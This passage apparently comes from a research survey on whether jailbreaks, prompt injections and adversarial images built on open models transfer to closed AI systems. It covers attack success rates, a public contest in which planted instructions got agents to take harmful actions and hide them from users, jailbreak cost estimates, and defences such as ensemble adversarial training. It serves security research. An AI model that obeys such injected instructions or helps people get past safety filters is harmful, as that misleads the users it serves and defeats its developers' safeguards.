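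| GCG text | 50.0 | 6.3 | 41.3 |

Both kinds of image did better than text on the surrogate and worse on the other models. Their gain on LLaVA was one request out of 80. Text was not reliable either. Strings built on 20 requests instead of ten succeeded only 7.5% of the time on LLaVA, less often than the requests alone.

The embedding-shortcut images were poor candidates for transfer. In a separate test with one image per request, their success rate on Chameleon-7B itself fell from 70.0% to zero when the model processed the images normally. Images from the one-hot shortcut still succeeded 47.5% of the time, so their failure on the other models is better evidence against transfer. Chameleon-30B was also a hard target. It refused 98.8% of the plain requests, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

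### Wrong descriptions do transfer

Results for the second kind of attack were very different. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three open CLIP encoders as surrogates and no language model. Their method, M-Attack, repeatedly enlarges a random crop of a photograph and adjusts the photograph so that the crop's encoding moves closer to that of a target picture. They altered 100 photographs, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and sent them to commercial models.

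To score an attack, the commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An older method that used a single CLIP encoder succeeded at most 2% of the time on all three, so unrelated descriptions rarely pass the threshold by accident.

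Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each target picture by hand, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the model's description. All the keywords appeared in 13% of cases for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. The descriptions usually included something related to the target picture, but seldom the whole scene.

The random crops mattered most. Without them, the altered photograph matched the target picture best on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least. This resembles the overfitting that Zou and colleagues suspected in long suffix searches. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%. Halving the permitted change to 8 steps left the success rate at 82% on GPT-4o but reduced it to 5% on Claude.

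Extended reasoning did not protect the models. OpenAI's o1 gave the wrong description 94% of the time, and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 35% of the time, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only about text and use the same vision components as the versions that don't reason.

### How much each extra surrogate adds

Three encoders is a small ensemble. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (not the team that attacked Clarifai in 2016), asked what happens with many more. Suppose the surrogates are random draws from the population of all models. Let $\hat{x}$ be the best attack on $T$ of them, $x^*$ the best attack on the whole population, and $\mathbb{L}$ the average loss over that population. With the usual classification loss and $D$ pixel values, the expected shortfall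 is about

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{L}(x^*)\big] \approx \frac{D}{2T}$$

so doubling the number of surrogates halves the distance to the best possible attack. Published classifiers are not random draws, since most of them learned from the same photographs, and Liu and colleagues treat the theorem only as motivation.

What they measured was the success rate. They built targeted attacks on ensembles of 1 to 64 classifiers and tried them on seven others. The results fitted

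$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the target's architecture and $C$ on details such as the chosen label. Each doubling adds $\alpha \log 2$, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains as much as going from one to two. The line must eventually flatten, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

The rule held only for some ways of combining the models. With an ordinary optimiser, the gradients of many classifiers pointed in unrelated directions, so they nearly cancelled out and the search stalled. Liu and colleagues had to use methods that favour directions the models agree on.

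They then replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP encoders and attacked nine vision-language models, trying to make them describe a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. An attack counted as a success if the model's description mentioned the intended object. The table gives averages over the five objects for six of the nine models.

| Target | Pixel change up to 8 steps | Pixel change up to 16 steps |
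|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% |

The target's size made little difference. Llama 3.2 90B was only slightly harder to fool than DeepSeek-VL 7B, which has about a thirteenth as many parameters. The object mattered much more. GPT-4o mentioned a cat 99% of the time and a car 52%. Liu and colleagues' headline claim of over 90% on GPT-4o is true for three of the five objects at the larger pixel change. Under a stricter measure, which also rejects visibly damaged pictures, rates were above 30% for most objects at the smaller change.

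The 73% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far above the 29% that Li and colleagues reported with the same limit on pixel changes. The nine extra encoders may explain part of the difference, but getting a model to mention a cat is also easier than getting it to give a description similar to that of a particular scene.

### Models from 2026

The M-Attack group has since repeated its test on newer models, comparing the original method with a new version, M-Attack-V2 (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*). In the table, "similar" is the share of attacks that pass the similarity threshold, and "all keywords" is the share in which every keyword appears. The first three rows are the 2025 results.

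| Target | M-Attack, similar | M-Attack, all keywords | V2, similar | V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 11% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 6% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 30% | 97% | 48% |

OpenAI's models became harder to fool between the two tests, and Anthropic's became easier to fool. The second test used a different judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the targets, but a stricter or more lenient judge should have moved both companies' rates in the same direction. The models themselves have probably changed, but outsiders can't tell how because the companies don't disclose the architectures.

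The new version improves transfer by removing noise from the gradients. An encoder cuts the picture along a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes what falls into each patch. Zhao and colleagues found that two crops that shared 60% of their area had gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1. They therefore average the gradients of $K$ crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the noise in different crops has average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

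$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging over ten crops with uncorrelated noise cuts the noise variance to a tenth of the original. The direction shared by many views of the picture remains, and it is more likely to work on another model.

Better surrogates also helped. Adding two other models to the CLIP ensemble, one of them a vision-language model with only 1 billion parameters, raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%, so a small surrogate was useful against a frontier system. The rates are noisy, though, because the main tests use only 100 pairs of pictures. The full method without the two extra models scored 60% on Astra in the main tests but 68% in a separate experiment on the method's components.

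Comparisons between rival methods are even less trustworthy. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports 26% for its own method on Claude 3.5 and 7% for M-Attack, whose developers had reported 29%. Zhao and colleagues report 1% for SGHA-Attack and 85% for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each team found that its own method did much better, though both say they follow M-Attack's protocol.

Other recent work also finds that commercial models are harder to attack than open ones but still vulnerable. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5.4, attributes the weaker transfer to a larger gap between surrogate and target, and uses an ensemble to compensate. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary browser interfaces, describing the same altered picture of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples,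 so they show that one picture can fool models from three companies, but not how often this happens.

### Why one attack transfers and the other doesn't

Every image encoder learns to tell elephants from pizzas, so every model has an encoding that means "elephant", and encoders trained on similar pictures are likely to recognize elephants by similar features. No ordinary picture means "comply with harmful requests", so a jailbreak search has to find some strange input to which a particular language model happens to react badly, and there is no reason to expect another language model to react the same way.

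In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, some surrogates and targets contained the same encoder, which must produce the same output for the same picture. The jailbreaks still failed, so the cause must lie later in the model, in the connector or the language model. A misdescription attack only requires the language model to report what the encoder gives it, as its developers trained it to do.

Similar encoders may also explain why misdescription transfers so well to commercial models. Open developers often build on CLIP, and a company's private encoder may have learned from much the same web pictures. Attacks succeed at nearly equal rates on reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model, which fits the idea that the vision components decide the outcome. But nobody outside the companies can check how closely their encoders resemble CLIP. Success rates fell for OpenAI's models and rose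 for Anthropic's, which suggests that the resemblance can change between generations.

Scoring accounts for another part of the contrast. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's description was somewhat similar to the target's, while Schaeffer and colleagues' judge looked for answers that would help someone do harm. Requiring the description to contain every keyword cuts the success rate against GPT-4o from 95% to 13%. This stricter standard doesn't remove the difference, because M-Attack-V2 still met it in nearly half of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

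The number of possible images, however, probably isn't what prevents jailbreaks from transferring. M-Attack's attacks transfer even though its limit of 16 steps allows more than $10^{200{,}000}$ versions of each photograph, vastly more than the number of possible suffixes. Having so many options may reduce transfer only when the attack's goal doesn't favour changes that other models would recognise. Running both attacks with the same surrogates against the same targets would show how much transfer depends on the goal, but none of these studies did so.

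### Attacking each model separately

If jailbreak images don't transfer, an attacker can still build a new one for each open model and use whichever works. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, measured this for four open vision-language models. Attacks on the individual models succeeded on 38.7% to 77.7% of requests, and at least one of the four gave a harmful answer to 89.1% of requests. Each attack was built on the model it was used against, so these are not transfer rates.

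The combined figure is evidence of shared weaknesses. If success on one model were unrelated to success on another, the four separate rates would imply that about 98% of requests break at least one model. The actual figure is lower, which means that the models tend to resist the same requests. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 are more closely related. Attacks succeeded on 34.3% of requests for the smaller model and 16.7% for the larger, and 38.9% of requests broke at least one of the two. About 12% must therefore have broken both, which is nearly three-quarters of those that broke the larger model. Related models can be weak on the same requests even when each needs its own image.

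## Evidence from deployed systems on whether open models help attackers

Attackers don't need an open surrogate to get harmful help from a closed model. They can write prompts by hand, or run a program that queries the closed model and revises its attempts. They can also download an open model and train away its refusals instead of attacking a closed one. A surrogate adds to the danger only if it has an advantage over these methods, such as a higher success rate, a lower cost or fewer attempts for the closed model's owner to notice. Transfer studies seldom test this, because they usually compare a transferred attack with no attack at all.

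### A public competition to hijack agents

The largest body of evidence on deployed agents comes from attacks written by people rather than search programs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants planted instructions in the emails, code and web pages that agents read while working for a user. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent checking for urgent emails mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

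Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate, which counts every failed draft as an attempt, ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the end, participants had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100% from an earlier contest, and a more generous way of counting may explain part of the difference.

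To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed these on all 13 models in the contest and on two others. The table groups the attacks by the model each one first succeeded against.

| Attacks first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44% to 81% |
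| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten a resistant model worked on many models, but those that had beaten a vulnerable one seldom worked on resistant models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found the same pattern among four open models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploit weaknesses common to how models follow instructions. Only 44 attacks on Opus succeeded out of about 12,000 attempts, so they were probably better crafted, which may also help explain the pattern.

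The contest results are unfavorable for an attacker with an open surrogate. The open-weight models were generally easier to break than the Claude and GPT models, so attacks that worked on them were the kind that transferred worst. An attack that broke Opus 4.5 directly would probably work on many other models, including open ones.

### How much practising on another model helped

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much it helps to send only attacks that have already worked on another model. Of the 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. The set included the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5, at least half of which worked again. That leaves at most 45 successes among the other 2,635 attacks, or 1.7%. An average attempt in the contest succeeded 0.5% of the time, so an attack that had worked on another model was at most three or four times as likely to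 work on Opus 4.5 as an average attempt. Attacks from Sonnet 4.5, another closed model, worked best.

The attacks developed on Qwen showed no gain: none of them succeeded. This makes a large benefit from practising on Qwen unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. If Qwen accounted for an average share of the set, about 206 attacks, a true success rate of 1.5% or more would have given at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. A rate of 0.5% would have produced only about one success on average.

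Gemini 2.5 Pro was a much easier target. About 45% of the whole set worked on it, compared with 8.5% of the attempts made during the contest. Some of that 45% came from attacks that participants had built on Gemini itself, but even if all of those (at most 369) worked again, at least 36% of the attacks built on other models also worked. Practising on another model could therefore multiply an attacker's success rate on Gemini by four or more, though an attacker with no practice model would have succeeded about once in 12 attempts.

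These estimates probably overstate how well attacks transfer. Participants could watch a strategy succeed on one model and adapt it to another, so some attacks may have been written with several models in mind. The clearest case is a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Gemini 3 Pro provides a cleaner test because it was not in the contest, so no participant could have adapted an attack to it there. About 16% of the attacks worked on it, although some had been developed against its predecessor.

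The contest also can't show what an attacker gains from having a model's weights, because participants only sent text to the open models and read the replies, as they did with the closed ones. None of the attacks needed gradients, so the results measure how handwritten injections transfer.

In the contest's transfer table, attacks that worked on Qwen failed on Opus 4.5 and almost always on Sonnet 4.5, but they probably worked fairly often on weaker closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, on which 51% of the whole set succeeded. Hofer and colleagues cite the contest as support for their broader finding that injections stay within a model family, pointing to 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Those 95 are weaker evidence than the table because Dziemian and colleagues apparently published them for posing little risk to closed models, so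 the number doesn't show how often attacks that work on Qwen fail elsewhere.

### Breaking closed models without a surrogate

Attackers can write jailbreaks by hand without a surrogate model, and some of these jailbreaks work on many models. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, in The Indian Express, reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing harmful requests as poetry.

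Skilled attackers who work directly on the target have done even better. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that experts had broken every system they tried. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, by which Davies means ones that keep working through the many exchanges a harmful project would need. On some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributed the increase to developers' engineering work rather than to smarter models, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

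Even unskilled attackers can succeed more often on some models by continuing the conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models and found that single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Using several messages raised the success rate by more than 54 percentage points on Gemini 3 Pro and on a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lowered it on three of Amazon's Nova models. A fixed attack string built on a surrogate model can't adjust to the target's replies in this way.

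Querying the target can also take less time than building an attack on a surrogate. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, a universal GCG search took about 21.9 hours on one high-end GPU, while a universal search with TAP, their query-based method, took about 2.4 hours.

### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four closed models. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a program to combine them. The techniques include giving the model a persona, encoding the request and inserting fake earlier turns in which the model complied. There are more than $10^8$ valid combinations, so they tested 1,000 random ones on each model, plus 500 that experts had assembled.

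A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The results date from the week of 13 July 2026.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
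| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last figure is an estimated lower bound on an attacker's costs, not an amount anyone spent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that an attacker using the same toolkit would probably have to spend more than that to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

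The counts of universal combinations support a smaller gap between models than the prices do. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of 1,000 was, so the true share is probably below about three in 1,000. Grok is thus probably at least 20 times easier to break by this method than either model, and Gemini at least six times easier. The rest of the more than hundredfold difference in price must come from the cost per attempt on each model and from the assumptions in the estimate. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

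None of these attacks was built on an open surrogate. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that refines an attack by repeated search, including GCG, so the leaderboard doesn't measure transfer. It does show the price of attacking without a surrogate. Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and in that case an open surrogate can save an attacker very little money.

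A surrogate could make a real difference against the two models that held, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because an attack that transferred from an open model might cost far less than $14,000. No one has published a test of a transferred attack on either model. An attacker would face an extra obstacle there, because developers now often put classifiers around the model to screen requests and replies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a harmful request then has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one. A search on an open chat model tests the attack against only one system, which isn't the attacker's target.

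Timm and colleagues reworded public jailbreaks because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The same techniques worked on both Grok and Gemini, though some worked better on one than on the other. An attacker can learn these techniques by reading about them.

### "Transferred straight to frontier systems"

CyberScoop interviewed Matt Fredrikson, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University who runs Gray Swan AI, in its podcast episode of 24 September 2026, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. In its introduction, CyberScoop refers to "jailbreaks found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems" but names no study, models or success rates. The wording is CyberScoop's and not necessarily Fredrikson's.

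The phrase is probably based on a 2023 paper by Zou, Fredrikson and colleagues. It describes the paper's results fairly for GPT-3.5 but is wrong for Claude 2, on which the suffixes almost always failed.

It poorly describes most results on later chat models and agents. Fredrikson is also a senior author of the contest paper, in which no attack from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues' injections from a small Qwen model also failed almost completely on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

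There is some recent evidence that attacks built on small open models work on larger, closed ones. The conversations Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss-120B mostly transferred to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but gpt-oss-120B is not a small model. Attacks built on small image encoders worked against GPT-6 Astra, but they made it misdescribe pictures and did not get past its refusals.

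Hofer and colleagues mention two other 2026 papers that report success on closed models. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard find suffixes without gradients and test whether they transfer to closed models that tokenize text differently. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompt injections, and report high success rates on several frontier models.

### Carrying over the search instead of the string

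*Claudini* (2026) could easily be mistaken for evidence that attacks transfer from small models to large ones. The researchers gave AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published methods for finding adversarial strings and asked them to write better ones. The agents tested each new method, read the results and tried again, largely without human help.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 developed attack methods on three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma). The task was to find a 15-token string that made the model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then ran the best method on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model that Meta built from Llama 3.3 and trained to resist prompt injection. They tried to make it answer with the single word "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The method succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared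 with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning.

This is a different thing from a transfer attack. Let $M$ be a search method, $S$ a surrogate, $T$ a target and $y$ the output the attacker wants. A transfer attack runs the search on the surrogate:

$$x = M(S, y), \quad \text{then try } x \text{ on } T$$

*Claudini* carries over only the method, and runs a new search on the target:

$$x' = M(T, y)$$

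The second search needs gradients from $T$, so an attacker can't run it on a closed model. The result shows that an algorithm tuned on small models can work well on a model ten times as large if the attacker has the larger model's weights. It doesn't show that any string found on a 7-billion-parameter model would have worked on the 70-billion-parameter one.

*Claudini* doesn't test transfer to closed models. Better search methods might still improve transfer by finding strings that work better on open surrogates, but *Claudini*'s methods are better mainly at lowering the loss, and Zou and colleagues' longer searches seemed to overfit the surrogates.

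A second experiment is more relevant to closed systems. The agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter that OpenAI released for developers to use, which decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. Their best method made the filter approve 80% of 40 harmful requests that were not used to develop the method, compared with 48% for the best existing method. If a company put this filter in front of a closed model, an attacker could use the filter's weights to develop the part of the attack that fools it on their own computer, so that part would not need to transfer from another model. The same message would still have to get past the closed model, which the experiment did not include.

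### Leaving the closed model alone

An attacker who mainly wants answers may not need a closed model, because they can retrain an open one until it stops refusing. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish describes his team's attempt to reverse a fine-tuned Llama model's safety training while keeping its ability to follow instructions. They turned to Llama 2 when Meta released it with more extensive safeguards.

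A retrained open model has several advantages over a transferred jailbreak. It works on every request, no company can patch it, and nobody else sees the questions. But it is only as capable as the model it was made from. A transferred jailbreak is therefore worth the trouble only for tasks that a closed model can do well and the best open model can't.

Even then, the attacker can choose which closed model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. An open surrogate would help most when an attacker needs a capability that only a well-defended closed model has, but the evidence that attacks transfer is weakest for those models.

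This reasoning doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection. The victim chooses which model to use, so the attacker can't switch to an easier one and gains nothing from a retrained copy of Qwen. Often the attacker won't even know which model will read the planted text. An injection that works on many models is then much more useful, and attackers can check for that cheaply on open models. But the contest suggests that open models are a weak test of whether an injection will work on the most resistant agents, and an attacker can usually open an account and test on those agents directly.

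The remaining advantage of a surrogate is secrecy. At the contest's 0.5% success rate, breaking Opus 4.5 would take about 200 attempts on average, all of which pass through Anthropic's servers. A company that noticed and blocked attackers after 20 attempts would stop most of them, but someone who had already developed an attack on a surrogate might need only one attempt. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly companies notice and block attacks, which none of these studies measures. The contest invited people to attack, and *AI Security Leaderboard* measures cost in dollars, so neither accounts for the risk of losing an account.

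### What each side of the open-weights debate can show

Some evidence supports the view that transfer is a drawback of open weights, and some supports the view that open models let researchers find weaknesses before criminals do. Researchers face the same dispute on a smaller scale when they decide what to publish, and the contest and *Claudini* teams made different choices.

Dziemian and colleagues published only those attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and shared the full set with the British and American institutes. This precaution is sensible if attacks on open models can also work on closed ones, and their data show that some can. *Claudini* was released with all its attack methods and code. It argues that the vulnerabilities exist anyway, so publishing them helps people build defences, while silence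 helps only the attackers who would have found them. It also argues that the methods have little potential for serious misuse because they need the target's gradients.

There is good evidence that attacks built on open models can transfer to closed ones, including Zou and colleagues' results on GPT-3.5, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' on GPT-5, and altered pictures that fool several companies' models. Tan and colleagues also found that a released model can expose private models that other companies build from it. But most of these studies compare their attacks with no attack or with an older transfer method. Hofer and colleagues ran one of the few tests comparing a surrogate with direct querying, and on GPT-5 direct querying worked better.

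On the other side, there is evidence that open models help researchers find weaknesses. Zou and colleagues' work on open models led them to warn four companies. *Claudini* showed that a model trained to resist injection could still fail every time, which would have been much harder for outsiders to discover if Meta had kept the weights secret. There is less evidence that finding weaknesses leads to fixes. GPT-4 became harder to attack with suffixes after 2023, but Luo and Han still broke GPT-3.5 on nearly every request in 2026. There is also no evidence that researchers find weaknesses before attackers do, since attackers don't announce what they have found.

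Both positions depend partly on whether attacks transfer from open models to closed ones, which would let outside researchers learn about closed models by studying open ones and let attackers exploit them the same way. If transfer is weak, releasing an open model does little harm to other companies' closed products and teaches outsiders little about them, which weakens the case against open weights but also part of the case for them. Researchers could still test defences on the open models themselves, which many people use.

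Attackers gain more from transfer than defenders do, however. A closed model's owner already has its weights and can attack it directly, so the defenders who benefit from a surrogate are mostly outsiders. Their findings help only after the owner has retrained the model or added a filter, whereas an attacker can use a working string at once. This difference matters more the longer companies take to respond, and the GPT-3.5 results suggest that they may never fully respond to attacks on older models.

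For a decision about one particular release, the useful figure is how much the new model adds to the surrogates that attackers already have. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of open models already available, $s$ the new one and $\mathrm{ASR}_T(\cdot)$ the best success rate on the target $T$ that an attacker can reach with a given set of surrogates, the added risk to $T$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_T(\mathcal{S} \cup \{s\}) - \mathrm{ASR}_T(\mathcal{S})$$

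Researchers could measure the effect of an open model's release by attacking the same closed model with only the surrogates available before the release, and then with the new one as well. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues came closest by using gpt-oss-120B, a strong new surrogate from the developer of GPT-5, one of their targets. But they used no other surrogate on the closed models, so their success on GPT-5 can't show whether the release made it easier to attack.

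No published case of real misuse is known to have relied on a transferred attack. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks, but they do not trace any of these to an attack built on an open surrogate. Transferred attacks would be hard to recognise, because the owner of a closed model sees only the finished message, and a readable jailbreak looks the same whether someone wrote it by hand or refined it on an open model first. Gibberish suffixes, the kind of transfer attack that researchers have studied most, would be easier to spot. Companies could search their logs for them and report how often they appear and how often they work.

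## Trials of defences against transferred attacks

A developer can't stop people from practising on open models, but it can try to make the resulting attacks fail on its own model. In the oldest method, adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer the altered inputs correctly. Oddly, the adversarially trained network in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment misread slightly more images under attacks built on an ordinary network than under attacks built on itself. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found the same effect on ImageNet photographs in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained it and proposed a remedy.

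### How a classifier learns to spoil its own gradient

Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss. Finding the worst change $\delta$ for every training image takes many gradient steps, so developers working with large image collections took a single step instead. Training can then lower the loss in two ways. The classifier can learn to label every image near $x$ correctly, which is what the developer wants. Or the loss surface around $x$ can become so sharply curved that one gradient step no longer leads to a harmful change. The harmful changes are still there, but the attack used in training doesn't find them.

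Tramèr and colleagues found this second outcome in an Inception v3 classifier that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. A single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. Its gradients were larger on average than the ordinary version's (0.17, compared with 0.10), but they were a poor guide to how the loss changed a little further from the image. When the researchers moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, the classifier's error rate under attack rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

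An attacker who builds attacks on a different model does not use the defended model's spoiled gradient. The adversarially trained classifier misread 36.3% of images under attacks built on Inception v4, compared with 26.6% under the direct single-step attack and 22.0% with no attack. Kurakin and colleagues had expected it to withstand transferred attacks, because it withstood single-step attacks and multi-step attacks rarely transfer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the problem more generally. A defence that hides gradients appears to defeat attacks that follow them, but attackers can get around it.

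### Training on other models' attacks

Ensemble adversarial training trains a classifier partly on attacks made with other classifiers whose parameters stay fixed. The classifier in training can't weaken those attacks by changing its own loss surface, so it has to learn to label the altered images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked versions, made with the classifier itself in some batches and with one of the fixed classifiers in others.

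They then tested each classifier with attacks built on models that were not used in its training. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 ImageNet images that each classifier misclassified, with pixel changes of up to 16 steps out of 256. The last column gives the result for the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks.

| Classifier | Attacks used in training | No attack | Direct single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
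|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | its own | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | its own and two other models' | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | its own and three other models' | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | its own | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | its own and two other models' | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

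When Inception ResNet v2 was trained on attacks built on itself, the worst transferred attack added 14.7 percentage points to its ordinary error rate. When the training also included attacks built on other models, the increase was 6.8 points. Adding attacks from a third outside model to Inception v3's training barely changed its results against transferred attacks. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on attacks built independently of the model being trained, and only a little from the variety of attacks.

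The defence did not protect against direct attacks that take several steps or start with the random move. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a classifier that resists the attacks it was trained on has bounded error on a future transferred attack, but the proof assumes that the new attack is not much stronger on average than the old ones.

That condition held for a while in a 2017 competition, where rival teams submitted attacks without being able to query the defences. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 in the first development round, correctly labelling 95.3% of attacked images and 97.9% of clean ones. Its team then published the model, which let rivals attack it directly, but most of the top final defences were built on it. The eventual winner averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

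In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that newer attacks transfer much better. The best of these cut the accuracy of the team's most robust ImageNet model to 22%, whereas the strongest 2017 attack had left it at 73% under a nearly identical limit on pixel changes. The team now considers multi-step adversarial training the better defence against both direct and transferred attacks.

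### Making the members of an ensemble disagree

A developer can also run several classifiers together and average their predictions. If an attack fools only one of them, the average should still be right. But classifiers trained on the same images tend to share weaknesses, so researchers have tried to train them to have fewer weaknesses in common.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members to agree on the right label and disagree about the wrong ones. For each image they remove the true label from a member's list of probabilities and scale the remaining numbers to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}$, diversity is

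$$\mathbb{ED} = \det\big(\tilde{M}^{\top}\tilde{M}\big)$$

For two members this equals $1 - \cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between their vectors. If both members put nearly all their remaining probability for a photograph of a cat on "dog", diversity is close to 0. If one chooses "dog" and the other "truck", it is close to 1. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, rewards

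$$\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log \mathbb{ED}$$

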